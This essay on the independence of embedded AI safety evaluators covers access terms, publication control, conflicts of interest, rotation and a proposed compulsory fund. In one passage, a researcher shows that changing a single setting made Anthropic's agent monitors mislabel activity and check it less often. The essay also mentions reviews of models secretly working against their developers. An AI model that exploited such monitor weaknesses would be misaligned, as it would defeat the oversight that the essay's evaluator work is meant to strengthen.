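The urgency of the work is a fair reason not to wait for a pooled fund, but it doesn't explain why the first evaluator had to be a sales partner. If Accenture stays in the role, it could publish the value of its other business with Anthropic and bar anyone who manages that business from influencing the pay or promotion of Faculty's evaluators.

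Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that by mid-October Anthropic had published its own criteria for evaluators, which include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could meet the dependence criterion and still fail the letter's test of other business. The letter's test is better for a large firm, because the firm may want to protect a contract even if it could survive without it.

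It was undecided in September who would control Accenture's reports, and Anthropic said the details were "still being worked out". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic said in October that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. Accenture is new to this role, so Anthropic can presumably block its early reports.

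### METR at Anthropic

METR got better terms on 15 October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the access that its chief executive had offered embedded evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access still excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories both sides defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes these terms from Anthropic's announcement. If METR publicly objects to a redaction, readers can trust the remaining text less.

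METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and its talks with Anthropic proceeded on the assumption that METR would pay for its own work. Critics have still questioned its independence, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR's statement about funding addresses only part of this criticism, because it doesn't cover donations from Anthropic's investors or friendships with Anthropic's staff. To address the rest, METR could publish its large donors' holdings in AI developers and a declaration for each of the six embedded staff, covering past jobs, family interests and close personal ties, much as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts. Critics should name the tie and the judgment they think it affected.

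METR's past work is some evidence that it will criticise Anthropic. It published its view that a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support the section's conclusion. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the system mislabel the agents' activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it (Charnock et al.). An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published either finding, but readers can't tell from published criticism what an evaluator chose to leave out.

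### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These agreements give the evaluators narrower access than METR has at Anthropic.

| Review | Subject and length | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Red-teaming, model behaviour and safeguards, within a five-year investment | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators |
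| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto, but narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, over four months | Redactions, and limits on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Redactions of confidential information |
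| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most detailed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI, and Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but it may not ask for them just because a finding is unfavourable.

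What employees tell Apollo is harder to publish. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company block publication of a claim by withholding confirmation when its staff are the only source.

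OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

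Staff may hesitate to talk even when the rules allow it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an employee who has watched colleagues lose their jobs may be less frank with an evaluator. A written promise from OpenAI not to punish staff for answering an assessor's questions would help, and METR has asked developers to allow private interviews.

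In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine has a conflict of interest too, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses. Nuclear inspections offer a respectable precedent for approval, since countries must consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a developer could use the same power to keep out a known critic. OpenAI should have to give a written security reason for each rejection, and the assessor should report how many people OpenAI rejected.

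The scope of a review can also limit its independence. OpenAI selected the training run for METR's review, though METR can set its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four reviews addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If that is right, OpenAI could receive four favourable reports while breaking those commitments.

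Goodfire's arrangement looks more like consulting than review. The "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This may be the most useful of the four arrangements for making models safer. But a firm that helps debug a training run shouldn't later certify that the run was safe, because it would be judging its own work, like an auditor checking accounts she prepared.

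### Disputes over publication

In September, both developers promised evaluators control over their findings. Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters anonymously. The companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals.

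Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened, and the METR agreement followed a week later.

The METR and Redwood Research report on the Hugging Face attack shows how a developer can affect a review without having a veto over it. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

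The evaluators said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by the findings. But they acknowledged that worries about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This pressure did not depend on a fee or a threat from OpenAI. Their candour is unusual and gives readers a reason to trust them more, but it also confirms that the developer's goodwill can affect what an evaluator writes.

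Anthropic's system of tiers creates a more direct incentive. Only evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, and Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review. Anthropic has not said that promotion depends on a favourable report, but SecureBio knows that the company it is reviewing will make the decision. The open letter warns against any reward that depends on findings, and access is valuable to an evaluator. Anthropic could publish the criteria for promotion in advance, limit them to matters such as security and accuracy, and let an outsider decide whether SecureBio meets them.

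Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. A developer with this right could read a damaging draft and end the review. A contract with such a clause should at least let the evaluator announce that the developer withdrew and say how far the work had progressed.

### Interests that money rules miss

Most disclosure forms would catch a $5,000 speaking fee but might miss $50,000 of free computing. An evaluator should declare free use of a model at the price she would otherwise have paid.

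The purpose of the credits matters as well as their value. OpenAI will give Apollo and Transluce the computing they need for their tests, much as a drug company supplies samples to a laboratory. Credits that evaluators can spend on their own research are closer to a grant.

**Future jobs** are harder to value because the offer may never come. An evaluator at a nonprofit may hope that a developer will hire her at several times her salary. A rule like the European Medicines Agency's on intended jobs would make her leave the review even if she did not yet have a signed offer.

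Organisations can have similar hopes. According to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners now know what OpenAI, a company Goodfire is assessing, might pay for it. An evaluator should disclose any talks about a sale, and a developer should agree not to buy the evaluator for a year or two after the review.

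**Friendships** create the opposite problem for rule-writers, because they can also improve a review. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell embedded evaluators things in conversation that they would not put in a formal document, perhaps including concerns they have not raised with managers. Evaluators would hear less under a rule against all social contact, so it would do more harm than good. It makes more sense to exclude partners, relatives, housemates and close friends of the people whose work is under review.

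**A company's power to end access** affects even an evaluator who pays her own way and has no friends there. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. Even a national testing body depends on a developer's consent. According to ITPro, Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of testing of Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time it had done so for one of its models. The reason may have had nothing to do with the institute's findings.

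Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't send its examiners away. Until a law gives AI evaluators a similar right to stay, contracts could require several months' notice before a company ends a review, and could let evaluators publish what they have found by then.

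Developers' efforts to protect their secrets can make this dependence worse. One proposal under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An evaluator with only one host has much more to lose from a harsh report than an evaluator with three, who could still work with the other two. A better way to protect secrets is to separate teams within the evaluator's organisation. METR does this at Anthropic, where even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's material. This prevents the team's colleagues from fully checking its judgments, but one or two senior reviewers with permission to see the evidence could do so.

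### Rotation and cooling-off in a small field

Rotating evaluators would stop them from growing too close to a developer, but each replacement means losing some knowledge of the developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who already know the systems and have the legal agreements in place can respond faster to an incident.

Few organisations are qualified to do this work, and embedded reviews already take staff away from research and from testing models before release. The number of people needed depends on how long each posting lasts and how long an evaluator must wait before the next one:

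people needed = posts × (length of posting + waiting time) / length of posting

Suppose five developers each host six evaluators, for 30 posts. If evaluators change developers every year without a break, 30 people are enough. If they must wait a year before working inside a competitor, the field needs 60 people, because half of them will be waiting at any time. Two-year postings with the same wait would need only 45, but would give evaluators longer to grow close to their hosts.

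A small field probably has enough evaluators for rotation, but not for rotation combined with long bans on working at competitors. One compromise is to replace two of the six evaluators every eight months, so that everybody leaves after two years but four people who know the systems always remain. The evaluation organisation would still want to keep its host, and partner rotation in financial auditing has the same weakness, because the audit firm still wants to keep its client.

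Charnock and colleagues propose cooling-off periods to protect developers' secrets, but the precedents they cite mostly restrict moves to the organisation under review. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client. These rules are a better model for protecting the review than for protecting secrets.

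A one-year ban on joining the reviewed developer would also leave the supply of evaluators largely intact, since it restricts people who want to leave the field. But the ban may discourage some people from becoming evaluators if they see the work as a route to a job at a developer.

Excluding everyone who ever worked for a developer would do much more harm, because former employees know where problems are likely to be and few other people may have that knowledge. A former employee who has sold her shares and did not work on the systems under review could reasonably return as an evaluator after a year or two. If she helped to build those systems, she should explain them to the team but take no part in judging them. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to increase the number of evaluators over time, so rule-makers could start with short waiting periods and lengthen them on a published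 schedule.

### A compulsory fund for evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund whose administrator, rather than the developer, would choose the evaluator and pay for the work in stages. A designation body would decide which organisations were qualified. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a role in governing the administrator.

Fees would depend on how much review work a company's models create, including how many models it has, how much they change and how hard they are to assess. Suppose the fund needs $100 million a year for 50 units of work, or $2 million per unit. A developer whose models account for 20 units would pay $40 million, and one with two units would pay $4 million. Companies would pay in advance, so none could wait for its report before deciding whether to pay.

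The money would go into five accounts. The largest would presumably pay for ordinary reviews. A protected reserve would cover incidents, retests and attempts to repeat earlier findings, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto this spending. The other three would support shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and the fund's administration.

Evaluators would bid for a review by submitting a plan. A committee with fixed-term members would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several evaluators were qualified, the committee could rotate assignments among them.

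The precedents for this arrangement differ in how secure their funding is. The board that inspects US audit firms has compulsory funding and can take legal action against companies that don't pay. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions, is funded by a trust that Meta can't revoke. Meta put in $130 million for the first six years, but the board depends on Meta to add more. A voluntary AI fund could face the same problem, and its evaluators would know when the money was due to run out.

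Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in the Accenture effort, twice the whole budget in the example above. The objection is stronger for smaller firms. Kalkar and colleagues eventually want contributions from companies that only use AI built by others, but a hospital that buys a scheduling tool shouldn't pay for tests of whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. Exempting companies below a minimum size and charging the rest on a sliding scale would solve most of this problem.

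**Speed** is a more serious problem, because leading developers release a new model about every two months. If bidding took five weeks and a challenge to the chosen evaluator took two more, the evaluator might not start until the model was being released. The fund could avoid this by assigning each developer an evaluator a year in advance and approving a short addition to the plan for each model.

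The plans could also slow evaluators down. Embedded reviews are valuable partly because evaluators can follow up on surprises, as METR and Redwood did when they asked OpenAI for better transcripts. Kalkar and colleagues would allow documented changes to a plan, but an evaluator might hesitate to make one if the fund could withhold her next payment. She could have a fixed number of days to spend on unplanned questions without asking permission.

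**Capture** would be harder to prevent. The fund would replace many private decisions with a few public ones, so anyone who influenced its committee could affect every review in the country. Most people who know enough to judge competing plans come from developers and evaluation organisations. Evaluators would also benefit from more compulsory reviews and larger budgets. Some of the people who propose the fund, including Chowdhury, a co-author of the paper, work for organisations that might apply for its money. This is no reason to reject the fund, but someone without a stake in it should set its budget.

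Kalkar and colleagues want the fund to have a budget approved by an outside public body, a yearly independent audit, and disclosure and recusal rules for its committee. They also say it may be wise to insulate the designation body from political changes. Recent history supports this, since US officials have dismissed whole scientific committees, citing conflicts or bias. If a minister could replace the fund's committee at will, evaluators would have to please the minister instead of the developers. Members should therefore be removable only for a stated reason specific to them, and should have a right to reply.

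The fund alone wouldn't give evaluators access to a developer's files. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information. An arbitration body would make binding decisions in disputes over what the developer must share.

### Three candidates for one review

An AI developer whose shares do not trade publicly needs an outside review of its newest model. Three candidates apply:

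- A consultancy earns $20 million of its $400 million annual revenue from the developer, for work unrelated to the review.
- A nonprofit relies on donors and takes no company money, but its proposed lead reviewer's husband owns shares in the developer.
- A university professor has $40,000 of free credits from the developer, which she uses for her own research.

The results below use the AEF-1 rule on shareholdings, the Illinois requirement that auditors be "competent" and "financially independent", and the two-part FDA test. The FDA wrote its test for individuals on government committees, so it needs some adaptation here.

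| Candidate | AEF-1 share rule | Illinois wording | FDA-style test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Pass, if its reviewers and their families hold no shares | Probably pass, depending on how the state measures dependence | Probably fail | End the other work and wait, or decline |
| Nonprofit | Lead reviewer fails | Organisation probably passes | Lead reviewer fails | Replace her |
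| Professor | Pass | Unclear | Possible appearance problem | Replace the credits or make them irrevocable |

**The consultancy** gets 5% of its revenue from the developer, so it would pass the Illinois test if the regulator set a 25% limit like EFSA's. But the result depends on which revenue the regulator counts. If the consultancy's AI division earns $50 million a year, the developer provides 40% of that, and the division's managers will care more about that share than the company-wide one.

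An FDA-style test would treat the consultancy's interests as its employees' own. Those interests would create a financial conflict if the review could directly and predictably affect the $20 million. That would be likely if the consultancy helped customers install the model under review, and less likely if it ran the developer's payroll. But even the payroll contract would make a reasonable observer wonder whether the firm would risk losing it.

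Replacing one consultant with another wouldn't help, because they all work for the same firm. The consultancy would have to drop its other work for the developer, wait perhaps a year before the review, and agree to take no new work from the developer for about as long afterward. Few firms would give up $20 million a year for a single review, so in practice the consultancy should decline. It could still answer the reviewers' questions about how businesses use the model.

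**The nonprofit** has a serious conflict that is easy to fix. The lead reviewer fails AEF-1 even if her husband owns only $1,000 of shares, because the rule has no minimum. The FDA's exemption for small holdings wouldn't apply either, since it covers only publicly traded securities. An agency could consider a waiver, but it would need to show that nobody else could do the job.

The Illinois wording might not cover this problem. The organisation is financially independent of the developer, and the requirement doesn't clearly extend to an employee's husband. A regulator could fix this by applying the requirement to everyone who works on the audit and to their households.

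Her husband may be unable to sell private shares quickly, so the nonprofit should appoint another lead. She should not edit the report or supervise her replacement, since she could influence the conclusion without casting a vote. The nonprofit should also check whether its donors own shares in the developer. If one donor provides half the nonprofit's budget and has $10 million invested in the developer, replacing the lead reviewer won't be enough.

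The professor passes AEF-1 because credits are not shares. Whether she is "financially independent" under the Illinois wording depends on her other research funding. The credits would make up 10% of a $400,000 annual research budget but half of an $80,000 one, in which case losing them could end a project. She may also fail the competence requirement if one person can't do the whole audit.

An FDA-style financial test counts what the reviewer could still lose. If she has spent $35,000 of her $40,000 in credits and the developer can cancel the rest, her current interest is $5,000. She might also hope for another $40,000 next year, which a sceptical reader would count even though the test would not. Her continuing relationship with the developer could also create the appearance of a conflict.

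The reviewer's university or a pooled fund could buy the remaining credits for $5,000. If neither does, the developer could promise in writing not to cancel them, and she could agree to accept no more credits for two years. She would still need free access to the model for the review itself, and she should declare that access separately.

If the review has to start next week, the nonprofit is the best choice, provided it has a second person who can lead the work and no large donor with a stake in the developer. The professor could join the team once somebody replaces her credits.
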